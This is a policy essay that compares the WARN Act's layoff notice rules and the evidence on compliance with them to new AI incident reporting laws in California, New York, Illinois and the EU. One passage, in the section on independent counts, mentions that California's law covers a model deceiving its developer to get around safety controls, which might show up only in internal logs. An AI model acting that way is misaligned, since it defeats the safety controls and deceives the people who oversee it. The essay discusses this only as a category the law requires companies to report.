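# What mass-layoff notice laws teach about setting thresholds for AI incident reporting

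## What layoff notice laws and AI reporting laws require

A layoff notice law requires an employer to warn people before it cuts a large number of jobs. The main one in the United States, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, took effect in February 1989 and requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for artificial intelligence (AI), which require certain companies to tell an authority when specified kinds of harmful or dangerous events occur. New York has also begun to ask employers whether AI contributed to their layoffs.

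The AI laws are too new to have much of a record, but the WARN Act has a long one in court cases, government audits and economists' studies. Its drafters had to decide many of the same questions, such as how small a company to cover and what to do about employers that don't give the required notice.

### The WARN Act and its state versions

In the simplest case, an employer with at least 100 employees that plans to close a plant, or to lay off a large part of the workforce at one site, must give written notice 60 calendar days before the job losses begin. It must notify the affected workers or their union, the state office that helps displaced workers, and the chief elected official of the local government. If a covered plant with 120 workers is to shut on June 30, the notices are due by May 1. In each notice, the employer must describe the planned action, state whether it is permanent, give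 the expected date, and name a company official to call.

The Congressional Research Service's 2013 primer, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, explains why the Act requires notice to workers, states and towns. Notice gives workers time to look for another job or arrange training, and it gives states and towns time to organize services and prepare for the effect on the local labor market. The Act only requires employers to give notice. Despite its name, it does not fund retraining, and a court that finds a violation cannot stop the closing or layoff.

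No federal agency receives WARN notices, and the country has no central register of them. The Department of Labor writes regulations and offers guidance, but it has no authority to investigate or enforce. In 2007 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required employers to also notify the Secretary of Labor, but the Senate did not act on it.

Members of Congress introduced the first federal bill on layoff notice in 1973. Interest grew with the deep recession of the mid-1970s and the factory closings that followed, and from 1979 Congress considered a notice bill every year. *Why WARN?*, a 1990 article by the labor economists Ehrenberg and Jakubson, sets out what the two sides expected. Supporters argued that notice would soften the shock, help people find work sooner, and leave time to save the plant through wage concessions, local tax relief or a new owner. They also argued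 that an employer that closes a plant does not pay the full cost, because its unemployment insurance taxes rise by less than the benefits its former workers draw, and because the town bears losses that the company does not pay for.

Opponents answered that announcing a closing could cause it, because customers would stop ordering, banks would stop lending, and a possible buyer would walk away. They also predicted that firms would hire fewer people if layoffs became more expensive. The drafters partly agreed, and the Act lets a company give shorter notice if it is trying to raise money or win business to keep a plant open.

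Much of the debate was over whether to require notice. Supporters of a mandate argued that very few workers would get notice without one, and the survey evidence favored them. Ehrenberg and Jakubson looked at workers who lost long-held jobs between 1983 and 1987. More than half said they had received notice or had expected the layoff, but only 20 percent had received written notice, and only 7 percent had received it at least two months ahead. Few states had acted. Massachusetts, Maryland and Michigan urged employers to give notice of plant closings. Maine, Wisconsin and Hawaii required it, with penalties that ranged from $50 per employee in Wisconsin to three months' wages and benefits per worker in Hawaii.

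Congress passed the Act in July 1988. President Reagan opposed it in principle, but it was an election year and he let it become law without his signature. The Congressional Research Service found that by 2013 Congress had changed only some of its terminology.

Some states have gone further than federal law. Bloomberg Government's *Layoff Surge Spurs Fresh Push to Update Federal, State WARN Acts* (2025) counted fifteen states with their own layoff notice laws, often called mini-WARN acts. New York requires 90 days' notice and covers companies with as few as 50 employees. Hawaii, Maine and New Jersey also require employers to pay severance. Ohio and Washington passed new laws in 2025, though one Ohio employment lawyer said the wording of his state's law left him unsure whether it had expanded employers' duty.

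### AI incident reporting

Incident reporting means telling an authority about a harmful or dangerous event involving an AI system after discovering it. Three US states have passed laws that require this of frontier developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose models. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force.

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). Developers must report any "critical safety incident", such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES also coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires. Both developers and members of the public can use its online portal.

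The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to review every developer's report and lets it send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public will see much less, because the reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly account with anonymized and aggregated information.

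California's reason for making the duty mandatory closely resembles the supporters' case in 1988. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that hosts the portal, the largest developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers report consistently or in enough detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a dilemma for governments: AI changes so fast that early rules may be bad, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. On that account, SB 53 is also largely a way to collect evidence for later laws.

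Governor Hochul approved a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments to bring it closer to California's law, as the law firm Davis Polk explained. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. By mid-November 2026, the office had opened registration for large developers, and the state's attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law.

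Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers must report incidents from that date. The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor do not begin until 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer must send each incident report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

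The three states' laws share much of their wording. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets out a reporting form with the same four items as California's, and Illinois uses the same items. New York and Illinois also let the public file reports, and both exempt developers' reports from freedom-of-information requests. New York's first public summary is due in January 2028, and Illinois's is due in January 2029.

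The European Union's AI Act contains two duties to report incidents. One concerns high-risk AI systems, a legal category for uses that can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts job applications. The company that provides such a system must report a "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes that, under amendments of July 2026, some providers will instead report to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that is now the sole supervisor of certain systems built on general-purpose models.

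This duty has little practical force yet, because the same amendments postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for stand-alone systems were to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for systems built into regulated products from August 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the bodies needed to apply the rules.

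The EU's other duty has applied since August 2025. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as having systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Office gained the power to enforce the rules for these models on August 2, 2026, according to the timetable in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models explains how to report, but a company that doesn't sign it must still report and show by other means that it complies. The scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers that sell into the EU, wherever they are established. From January 2027, a single incident at an American developer could therefore require reports to authorities in California, New York, Illinois and the EU.

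### Impact reporting

Impact reporting covers AI's effects on people, which here mainly means its part in job losses. New York added this reporting to its existing layoff notice, which already had a recipient, a deadline and a set of covered employers. Since 2025, an employer that files the notice with the state's Department of Labor must also disclose whether AI or automation tools led to the layoff.

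### The parts of a reporting duty

All these laws have the same seven parts. Each defines the covered party, often by a coverage threshold such as a number of employees, and the trigger, the event that creates the duty to report. Each also sets the deadline, the required content, the recipient, the exceptions and the penalty for failing to report. The table compares the WARN Act with SB 53, the only one of the state AI incident laws now in force.

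| Part | WARN Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered party | Employers with 100 or more employees | Developers of frontier models, defined by the computing power that went into training |
| Trigger | A plant closing or mass layoff above a set size | A critical safety incident |
| Clock | 60 days before the job losses | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
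| Content | The planned action, whether it is permanent, its date, a contact | The date, why the event qualifies, a plain description, whether it involved internal use of the model |
| Recipient | Workers or their union, the state, the local government | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour disclosure, police or another suitable authority |
| Exceptions | Shorter notice for companies seeking rescue, unforeseeable circumstances and natural disasters | No listed excuse for lateness; compliance with an approved federal rule can take the place of the state duty |
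| Sanction | Back pay and benefits, through lawsuits by workers, unions or local governments | Civil penalties, through a suit by the attorney general |

The parts of a notice law depend on one another. A short deadline does little if the trigger is so narrow that few events meet it, and a heavy penalty does little if nobody outside the company can tell that an event took place. It helps to study each part separately because a low number of reports might mean that few events happened, that the threshold excluded most of them, or that companies ignored the law, and each calls for a different response.

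Under SB 53, the developer has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so every report contains a legal judgment by the company that files it. A layoff notice needs no such explanation. The recipients differ even more. Layoff notices reach people who stand to lose money and who can sue. The reporting sections of the three state AI laws do not require anyone to tell the people harmed by an incident, and Illinois expressly rules out a private right of action, which would let injured people sue under the statute.

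### Where layoffs and AI incidents differ

An employer chooses the date, site and size of a layoff, so it can count the affected workers before the duty to give notice arises, and it can adjust that count. A developer rarely plans for its model to hurt someone or escape its control, so it first has to find out that this has happened. Under all three state laws, the reporting clock starts when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred. Some lessons from layoff law will therefore apply only weakly to AI incidents. For example, an employer could easily split one large layoff into two small ones, but it is hard to imagine a developer splitting an accident. A developer can still choose how closely to watch its models and how to classify what it sees, and either choice could keep an event below a reporting threshold.

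The WARN Act makes an exception for layoffs forced by business circumstances that an employer could not reasonably foresee. The employer no longer owes the full 60 days' notice, but Ehrenberg and Jakubson note that it must still give notice when those circumstances force the layoff. Disputes under this exception depend on what a company knew and when it should have known it. They are probably a better guide to AI incident reporting than the ordinary 60-day notice.

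People harmed by an AI system may also know less about what happened to them than laid-off workers do. Laid-off workers know that they have lost their jobs and whether they got notice first. Bloomberg Government found more than 200 federal lawsuits citing the Act over the year to December 2025, and a legal director at the Sugar Law Center, which represents workers, said his colleagues frequently hear from people who never got the notice they were due. By contrast, the European Commission observes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether a job applicant or a person seeking public benefits was treated unfairly. The victim of a cyberattack may know about the attack but not that an AI model carried it out.

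The AI laws partly make up for this. Members of the public can file reports in all three states, and California and Illinois protect employees who raise concerns about the gravest risks. An agency could use this information to check whether a company has failed to report an incident. But these channels depend on a few well-placed people noticing an incident and deciding to report it, whereas a mass layoff has at least dozens of witnesses with a direct interest in it.

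A layoff notice comes before the harm, while workers still have a wage and can use the time to look for another job. Each lost day of notice makes it less useful, and the Act accordingly sets damages by the day. An AI incident report comes after the harm, so it cannot give people already hurt time to prepare. It can help officials stop the harm from spreading and add to what governments know about how AI systems fail. A report that arrives a month late is much less useful for containing harm but only a little less useful for learning about failures, so the case for a strict deadline depends on which purpose a legislature cares about more.

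Some provisions of the state AI laws do address harm that could still happen. The 24-hour disclosure is for cases where people are still in danger. Large developers must also send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. Those summaries describe what might happen, so in that respect they are closer to a layoff notice than to an accident report.

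The comparison is also limited because AI reporting will probably produce far fewer cases than layoff notices do. Just over 39,000 workers received WARN notices in October 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. With so many cases, researchers can look for patterns, such as an unusual number of layoffs just under the legal threshold. Few companies train models large enough to fall under the state AI laws, and the events they must report should be rare. Comparable statistics on AI incidents may never exist, which makes the layoff evidence more valuable but also makes it harder to check whether its lessons apply to AI.

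Hardly any of this applies to New York's question about AI and layoffs. The employer has planned the layoff, the workers know about it, and the notice comes before it happens. The difficulty is with the content of the notice, because only the employer can know why it is cutting the jobs, and it may have several reasons.

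## How often employers give the notice the law requires

No agency checks whether employers comply with the WARN Act, so researchers have estimated compliance from other records. The most complete estimate comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. For 2001, it found a notice for only about a third of the layoffs and closings that appeared to require one. Economists have also studied whether the Act made notice more common. Newer research contradicts the standard view, held for thirty years, that it hardly did.

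### Layoffs and notices in 2001

GAO's *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003) used a list of layoffs that did not depend on employers having filed a notice. The list came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which tracked mass layoffs through unemployment insurance. When at least 50 people filed new claims against one establishment within five weeks, the state agency telephoned the employer to ask how many people had lost their jobs, why, for how long, and whether the site would stay open. Layoffs that lasted more than 30 days went into the statistics. GAO then collected the notices that employers had filed with the states for the same year.

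BLS had counted 8,350 layoffs and closings in 2001, in which about 1.75 million people lost their jobs. It removed those that seemed to fall outside the Act.

| | Layoffs | Closings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events in the BLS statistics | 7,097 | 1,253 | 8,350 |
| Removed: size of workforce unknown | 1,070 | 50 | 1,120 |
| Removed: fewer than 100 employees | 206 | 159 | 365 |
| Removed: not privately owned | 125 | 1 | 126 |
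| Removed: less than a third of the workforce | 3,210 | n/a | 3,210 |
| Removed: seasonal work | 1,254 | 10 | 1,264 |
| Removed: contract completed | 165 | 6 | 171 |
| Removed: leave, labor disputes, weather, disasters | 119 | 1 | 120 |
| Appeared to require notice | 948 | 1,026 | 1,974 |
| Share of these with a notice | 26% | 46% | 36% |

About half of the removals came from the one-third rule, which exempts a layoff of 50 to 499 workers if it affects less than a third of the site's workforce. The rule does not apply to closings, which is the main reason 82 percent of closings appeared to require notice, compared with 13 percent of layoffs.

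BLS then looked for notices for the 1,974 remaining events and found them for 717. Employers gave notice more often for closings than for layoffs, perhaps because it is harder to tell whether the Act applies to a layoff. Where BLS found no notice, some employers may have paid their workers instead or asked them to sign away their rights.

Many of the notices that employers did file were late. GAO read a random sample of 555 notices and estimated that 68 percent were dated at least 60 days before the job losses. The average notice period was 49 days. If 68 percent of the 717 events with a notice had the full 60 days, that would be about 490 events, or a quarter of those that appeared to require notice and 6 percent of all mass layoffs and closings that BLS counted.

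These last figures are rough. GAO drew its sample from all the notices that states had received, most of which did not match a covered event, so the share on time among the 717 could be higher or lower. BLS had promised employers confidentiality, so GAO could not call them to check whether they owed notice. Some of the 1,120 events with an unknown workforce size were probably covered too.

The quarter is best read as the share of covered events for which workers had the full 60 days to prepare. The other three-quarters of employers did not necessarily break the law. Short notice is sometimes legal, and the late notices in GAO's sample include those from employers that claimed one of the Act's exceptions.

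### Why there were more notices than covered layoffs

The states sent GAO 5,349 notices for 2001, but only 1,974 events appeared to require one. If each matched event had only one notice, more than 4,600 notices matched no covered event.

GAO attributed this to the many employers that give notice when they don't have to. The Act encourages them to, and an employer unsure whether it is covered has good reason to give notice, since failing to give a required notice can cost it up to 60 days' pay and benefits for each worker. State records still include voluntary notices. The Mississippi Department of Employment Security's *Worker Adjustment & Retraining Notifications* (2026) lists seven notices for the first three months of the year and classes three as non-WARN. One came from a truck-body manufacturer that gave 90 days' notice before laying off 86 people.

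Some of the surplus came from how states kept records. Arizona, Georgia and Tennessee could not separate WARN notices from others, so they sent GAO both. Six states, including New York and Michigan, sent notices going back to July 2000. When GAO asked for copies of the 600 notices it had originally sampled, the states could not supply 40 of them. They had lost or destroyed some, but in other cases there had never been a notice, and the state had learned about the layoff from another source, such as a newspaper.

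A surplus this large also makes the 36 percent figure less certain. BLS matched events to notices only by employer name and state. It could have missed a match, and counted the event as having no notice, if a parent company filed the notice in its own name and the unemployment claims named its subsidiary. If one in ten of the unmatched notices belonged to a covered event, and each to a different one, the number of events with a notice would rise from 717 to about 1,180, and the share from 36 percent to 60 percent.

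Matching mistakes could also make compliance look better than it was. If a retailer closed two stores in the same state but gave notice for only one, it might have received credit for both. GAO gave no error rate for the matching, so it is hard to know which kind of mistake was more common.

The BLS statistics also left out some layoffs that the Act covers. An employer that cuts 50 jobs over 90 days may owe notice, but the statistics include the layoff only if at least 50 people file unemployment claims within a five-week period. Some notices that looked voluntary may therefore have been mandatory.

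Even with generous allowances for these errors, a large share of covered events probably had no notice. An earlier GAO study supports this.

### The 1990 count

GAO first studied compliance for 1990, the second year of the Act. Morra (1993) presented the agency's results to a Senate subcommittee in *Dislocated Workers*. GAO identified 149 closings in 11 states that appeared to require notice and found that 54 percent of the employers had not filed notice with the state. The 46 percent that had filed was the same share as for closings in 2001.

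GAO reviewed 397 notices from across the country and found that 29 percent gave workers less than 60 days, close to the 32 percent in the later study. About 54 percent of the notices reached state officials less than 60 days before the job losses, and 20 arrived afterward. A late notice to the state could delay its help even if the workers had heard on time. The 2001 figure of 68 percent is based on the dates employers wrote on their notices, so it may overstate how much time state officials had.

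Together, the two studies show no sign that employers complied more as the Act became established. In 1993, GAO suggested that Congress consider giving the Department of Labor the power to enforce the Act. GAO's web page for *Dislocated Workers* (1993), the full report behind Morra's testimony, records that Congress has not acted on the suggestion.

### Whether the Act made notice more common

Some employers gave notice before the Act required it, so compliance rates alone don't measure the Act's effect. To estimate that effect, economists have used the Displaced Worker Survey, which the government attaches to its monthly household survey every two years. Interviewers ask people who lost a job, for example because a plant closed or work ran short, whether they had written notice at least a month ahead. The Act requires 60 days, but if more employers gave that much, more workers would also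 report getting at least a month's notice.

Addison and Blackburn (1994), in *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*, used this survey to compare job losses from 1983 to 1988, when notice was mostly voluntary, with those from 1989 to 1991. They found that the Act had at most a small effect on notice of the length it requires. They attributed this partly to its thresholds, which excluded many firms and layoffs. They also considered whether employers didn't know about the Act, ignored it or arranged their layoffs to avoid it, but found no strong evidence for any one of these explanations.

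Three decades later, Bruce Fallick, Dylan Jacobs and Pawel Krolikowski repeated the analysis in the Cleveland Fed's *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* (2024). They used surveys through 2022 and a sample of about 45,000 displaced workers. Their results were similar for the years that Addison and Blackburn had studied, with about 9 percent of workers who lost their jobs in 1990 and 1991 reporting a month's written notice. But the share rose to about 20 percent among those who lost their jobs in 1992 and 1993, just after Addison and Blackburn's data ended, and it stayed around that level for the next three decades.

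Neither percentage is a compliance rate, because the survey includes people who lost jobs at small firms and in small layoffs, where the Act often didn't require notice. Even if every covered employer had obeyed the Act, many of the workers surveyed would still have had no notice.

The longer data clearly refute the claim that notice did not increase, but it is harder to prove that the Act caused the increase. The Cleveland Fed economists point out that notice increased at the same time in different regions, as one would expect from a federal law. However, any other national change in the early 1990s could have produced the same pattern. The economists did not compare workers from firms just above and just below the Act's threshold of 100 employees, which would have been a stronger test. The Act still seems the most likely cause. The increase lasted thirty years, through several recessions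 and recoveries, and it is hard to think of another change in 1992 that would have had such a permanent effect.

### Why the increase came late

If the Act caused the rise in notice, it took about three years to do so. The Cleveland Fed economists say they have no definitive explanation for the delay, but they suggest two reasons. Many employers did not know about the Act or were confused by it. In GAO's 1993 study, a third of the employers surveyed said they were unaware of its provisions or unclear about them. Employers may also have doubted that anyone would sue to enforce it. By the economists' count, few federal lawsuits in the first couple of years appeared to concern WARN violations, and the number began to rise in 1991, shortly before notice did.

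This order of events is consistent with lawsuits frightening employers into complying, but there were few lawsuits. Morra knew of only 66 by December 1992, nearly four years after the Act took effect. The Department of Labor had estimated about 7,000 closings and mass layoffs in 1990 and 1991. Even if all 66 suits had concerned those two years, fewer than one event in a hundred would have led to a lawsuit. If only a quarter of the events required notice, as in 2001, about one in 25 of those would have led to a lawsuit.

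A small number of lawsuits can still change what employers do, especially if employers' lawyers hear about the cases and warn their clients, but the count cannot show whether that happened. Lawsuits may also have increased because there were more layoffs to sue over, or because workers and employers were learning about the Act at the same time, which would explain both the lawsuits and the notices.

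Confusion about the details probably matters less than the economists suggest, because it continued after notice rose. In 2003, when notice had been at the higher level for a decade, GAO found that state offices were still receiving thousands of inquiries a year from employers and workers, many about whether the Act applied. It seems more likely that employers needed to learn that the Act existed and that ignoring it could be expensive.

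GAO's figures are hard to reconcile with a late increase. GAO found notices for 46 percent of covered closings in both 1990, when the worker survey did not yet show any change, and 2001. GAO also compared its 1990 results with a survey of employers from before the Act and concluded that notice had already become much more common.

The length of the notices does not explain the disagreement. In GAO's sample for 1990, only about one notice in seven gave workers less than 30 days, so most of the others should have counted in the worker survey. However, GAO looked at closings in 11 states, whereas the survey covers many kinds of job loss and relies on people to remember a notice they may have received two years earlier. There is fairly good evidence that notice increased after the Act, but the date of the increase is still uncertain.

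### Newer figures on late notice

Recent national figures on compliance are hard to find, as Bloomberg Government noted in 2025, but researchers can use the notices that states publish to calculate how far ahead employers filed them. The workforce data company Revelio Labs did this for notices filed since 2019. Its *WARNing* (2025) reported that more than 60 percent of notices in 2024 came at least 60 days before the layoff, compared with 13 percent in 2020, when the pandemic forced many businesses to close suddenly.

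In 2023 and 2024, notices clustered at exactly 60 days before the layoff and on the day of the layoff. Revelio Labs attributes the same-day notices mainly to the Act's exceptions, such as unforeseeable business circumstances. That may be right, but the dates alone don't show which employers had a valid excuse. Notice periods also varied widely by state, with a median of 28 days in Mississippi and 92 days in New Jersey, which has its own stricter law. Bloomberg Government cited an analysis by the news site AL.com of notices that Alabama had published since 1998. It found that most employers that gave notice of large layoffs or closings gave less than 60 days.

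All of these figures leave out employers that filed nothing, which can make a notice law look much more successful than it is. In 2001, employers filed more than 5,000 notices, about two-thirds of them on time and 90 percent with all the required information, but most covered layoffs and closings had no matching notice. GAO could discover this only because BLS had a separate list of layoffs.

### An independent count of AI incidents

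That list came from unemployment claims, which are a useful check on employers. Laid-off workers file them because they need the money, so a layoff enters the record even if the employer says nothing and doesn't obey the WARN Act. Each claim also identifies the employer, so officials can match it to a notice.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Plant Closings, Mass Layoffs, and Worker Dislocations*, Congress ordered the collection of data on plant closings in a 1982 job-training law, six years before it passed the WARN Act. But Morra noted that the federal budget for 1993 eliminated the BLS program, which was then the only source of information on closings and layoffs. BLS was collecting the data again by 2001, and the second GAO study depended on it.

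Nothing similar exists for AI incidents. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor collect cases mainly from news coverage, so they are useful for failures that become public but are likely to miss those that stay inside a company.

How much an outsider could find out depends on the kind of incident. A death caused by loss of control over a model would produce a death certificate and perhaps a police investigation, though neither would necessarily mention an AI system. But according to the National Law Review, SB 53 also requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around safety controls. If this happened while a developer was using the model internally, the only evidence might be in the logs of the same company that had to report it.

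California's first annual summary of incidents will therefore be difficult to interpret. It is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary could include how many reports Cal OES reviewed in the first year, what kinds of incidents they described, and how many involved internal use of a model, since the reporting form has a question about this.

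The summary may not show whether the reports were on time. The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, but the statute, as published by Counsel Stack, only requires the form to ask for the date of the incident. Unless Cal OES also asks when the developer discovered the incident, a report that arrives two months after it happened could be prompt or very late.

The published summary may also contain little detail. It covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, and the office does not have to review reports from the public. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. With so few developers, even a breakdown by type of incident could reveal which company was involved, so the office might publish little more than a total.

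The total number of incidents Cal OES reports would not measure compliance, because if it reports three, there may have been three or thirty. The history of the WARN Act is also a reason not to judge the AI incident reporting law by its first year. Frontier developers are few and have good lawyers, so they are much less likely than employers in 1989 to be unaware of their duties, but they may be just as unsure whether the state will enforce those duties.

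Cal OES could estimate the total number of incidents by comparing reports from developers with reports from the public. Suppose developers reported 12 incidents, members of the public reported 8, and 4 incidents were on both lists. Developers would then have reported half of the incidents the public reported. If they also reported half of the others, the true total would be about 24. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It works only if appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. That is doubtful here. A dramatic accident would probably reach both lists and a quiet one might reach neither, so the estimate would be too low. With so few incidents, it would also be very imprecise.

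For incidents inside a company, someone would need access to the company's records. If the outside auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 can read internal logs, they could count the events that met the definition and then check which ones the developer had reported, much as BLS did with layoffs and notices.

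## Which companies must report

The WARN Act covers private employers with at least 100 full-time employees. Employers leave out of that count anyone who works fewer than 20 hours a week or has worked there for fewer than six of the last 12 months. GAO describes an alternative test for employers that rely heavily on part-time staff, which covers those with at least 100 employees who together work at least 4,000 hours a week, not counting overtime. A retailer with 80 full-time employees who work 40 hours a week and 50 part-time employees who work 16 would fail the first test but meet the second, because its 130 employees together work exactly 4,000 hours a week.

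In 2003, GAO reported that employers above the limit made up less than 2 percent of all employers but employed 64 percent of the labor force. Because most businesses are tiny, a legislature that regulates only large employers can reach most workers and spare almost every business the paperwork.

The limit also excluded only 3 percent of the large layoffs and 13 percent of the large closings that BLS counted in 2001. This is partly because BLS counted only job losses that led to at least 50 unemployment claims, and an employer with fewer than 100 workers has to cut more than half of them to reach that number.

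### State laws that cover smaller employers

Several states have tried to reach more workers by lowering the limit. *A Word of WARN-ing* (Malik and Rabier, 2025) covers seven states whose laws took effect between 2003 and 2019. The table shows the rules as they stood during the study.

| Law | Smallest employer covered | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| Federal WARN Act | 100 employees | 60 days |
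| New Hampshire | 100 | 60 days |
| New Jersey | 100 | 60 days |
| California | 75 | 60 days |
| Illinois | 75 | 60 days |
| New York | 50 | 90 days |
| Vermont | 50 | 30 days |
| Iowa | 25 | 30 days |

Malik and Rabier used the Displaced Worker Survey, which the Cleveland Fed also used. They began with 49,269 people who had lost jobs and ended with 17,086. They dropped people who had moved since losing their jobs, because the survey records only where people live now. They also dropped states that already had a notice law or only encouraged notice. They then compared how notice changed in the seven states with how it changed in states that never passed a notice law.

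In the seven states, 29.2 percent of displaced workers reported receiving at least a month's written notice before the laws, and 32.3 percent did afterward. After adjusting for differences between workers, occupations, states and years, Malik and Rabier estimated that the laws raised this share by 4.1 percentage points. The increase was 6.8 points in the states that covered employers with fewer than 75 workers and 3.4 points in the others.

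That difference is consistent with lower limits working, but it is weak evidence that they do. A gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28). The states with the lowest limits also changed other things. New York lengthened the notice period, and Iowa and Vermont dropped the one-third rule. Malik and Rabier also found a larger increase in states that gave workers no right to sue, about 8 points compared with 2 to 3 elsewhere. Taking away the right to sue is unlikely to make employers more careful. Malik and Rabier suggest that other features of those states' laws may explain the larger increase. Other features could also explain the apparent effect of the size limits. With only seven states, it's very difficult to separate the effect of one feature from that of another.

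### Whether longer notice helped workers

Malik and Rabier also asked whether workers with at least a month's notice were less likely to be out of work after losing their jobs. Simply comparing them with other displaced workers could mislead, because employers may give more notice to workers who would find new jobs easily anyway. In the states with their own laws, workers who received notice had been in their jobs longer and earned more than displaced workers as a whole.

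To get around this, Malik and Rabier used the state laws as an instrument, meaning something that changes how much notice workers get but does not affect their job prospects in any other way. In its simplest form, the method divides the change in joblessness after the laws by the change in notice. They estimated that long notice reduced joblessness by 72 to 79 percentage points, which they call implausibly large.

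The instrument was weak because the laws changed notice so little. An estimate of 72 points means joblessness fell by about 3 points while notice rose by about 4. If half of that 3-point fall came from chance or a better local job market, the estimate would also halve. Economists measure an instrument's strength with an F-statistic and often want a value of at least 10. In this study it ranged from 1.5 to 7.4.

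Malik and Rabier then used another method, which gives more weight to workers who probably received notice because of the law. They estimated that long notice reduced the chance of any joblessness by 5.3 percentage points and the chance of more than a week without work by 6.0 points. They summarize the effect as 4 to 7 points. About 88 percent of the displaced workers spent some time jobless, so even a 7-point reduction would leave most workers with long notice jobless for a while. The estimate was larger, at 9.2 points, for workers with no education beyond high school, though Malik and Rabier urge caution about that figure. The estimated effects on pay and on the length of unemployment were too imprecise to interpret.

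These numbers are believable, but they are close to the 4.8 and 4.9 points that Malik and Rabier found without an instrument. The new method still relies on the same small change in notice, so the instrument may not have removed the bias it was supposed to fix. Longer notice probably helps some workers avoid a spell without work, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Why the Cleveland Fed found no effect

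The Cleveland Fed economists concluded that state laws covering more layoffs had no discernible effect on how many workers got notice. They plotted the share of workers who got a month's notice in three large states with such laws and three without. The share showed no convincing increase in any of the three states when its law took effect.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The economists warned that their estimates for single states had wide margins of error, so they could easily have missed a rise of 4 points. Malik and Rabier combined seven states, which makes a small change easier to detect. Their sample also included Iowa and Vermont, which are too small for the Cleveland Fed's method and went further than most states in extending coverage.

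Malik and Rabier also studied a narrower group of workers. In states that kept the one-third rule, most of their analyses excluded layoffs that were not closings, because the law often did not apply to them. When they analyzed only these layoffs, they found an increase of 0.7 points in states that kept the rule and 2.9 points in states that dropped it. Neither increase was statistically significant, so the two studies largely agree about ordinary layoffs.

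Leaving out those layoffs may also have inflated the main estimate. GAO found that employers give notice more often for closings than for layoffs. Malik and Rabier describe the workers they left out as "treated cases," which may mean only those who lost their jobs after a state law took effect. If so, they compared closings after the law with both closings and layoffs before it, and notice would seem to rise even if no employer had changed its behavior.

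The most likely explanation for both results is that the state laws modestly increased notice among newly covered workers and hardly changed the overall share. The Cleveland Fed economists note that the laws expanded coverage only modestly. Lowering the limit from 100 employees to 75, as California and Illinois did, adds only a narrow band of employers.

### Firms that report 49 employees in France

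A size limit can also fail because companies misreport their size. In France, firms with at least 50 employees have extra duties concerning works councils, profit-sharing and accounting. Far more firms report 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns. Economists call such an excess of cases just below a legal threshold "bunching", and have often taken it as evidence that firms avoid hiring a fiftieth worker.

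In its policy brief *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, the French research institute IPP checked the tax returns against administrative data on all employees. The peak at 49 should have appeared in both sources if firms were really stopping there, but it disappeared entirely in the administrative data. IPP concludes that a significant proportion of firms deliberately report too few employees, which lets them escape the duties without staying small.

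Some of the discrepancy could come from how people are counted. The legal headcount is hard to calculate, and a slightly different count in the administrative data could blur a real peak at 49. But IPP also gives a convincing reason for firms to misreport. Nobody outside the firm can look up its legal headcount, so in practice some of its duties depend on the number it declares, and it seems to risk little by declaring a false one.

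The brief also casts doubt on earlier estimates of what these duties cost. Some studies assumed that firms just below the limit had stayed small to avoid the duties, and calculated the cost from the growth those firms seemed to have lost. If many of them had actually grown but reported 49 employees, the studies counted losses that didn't happen.

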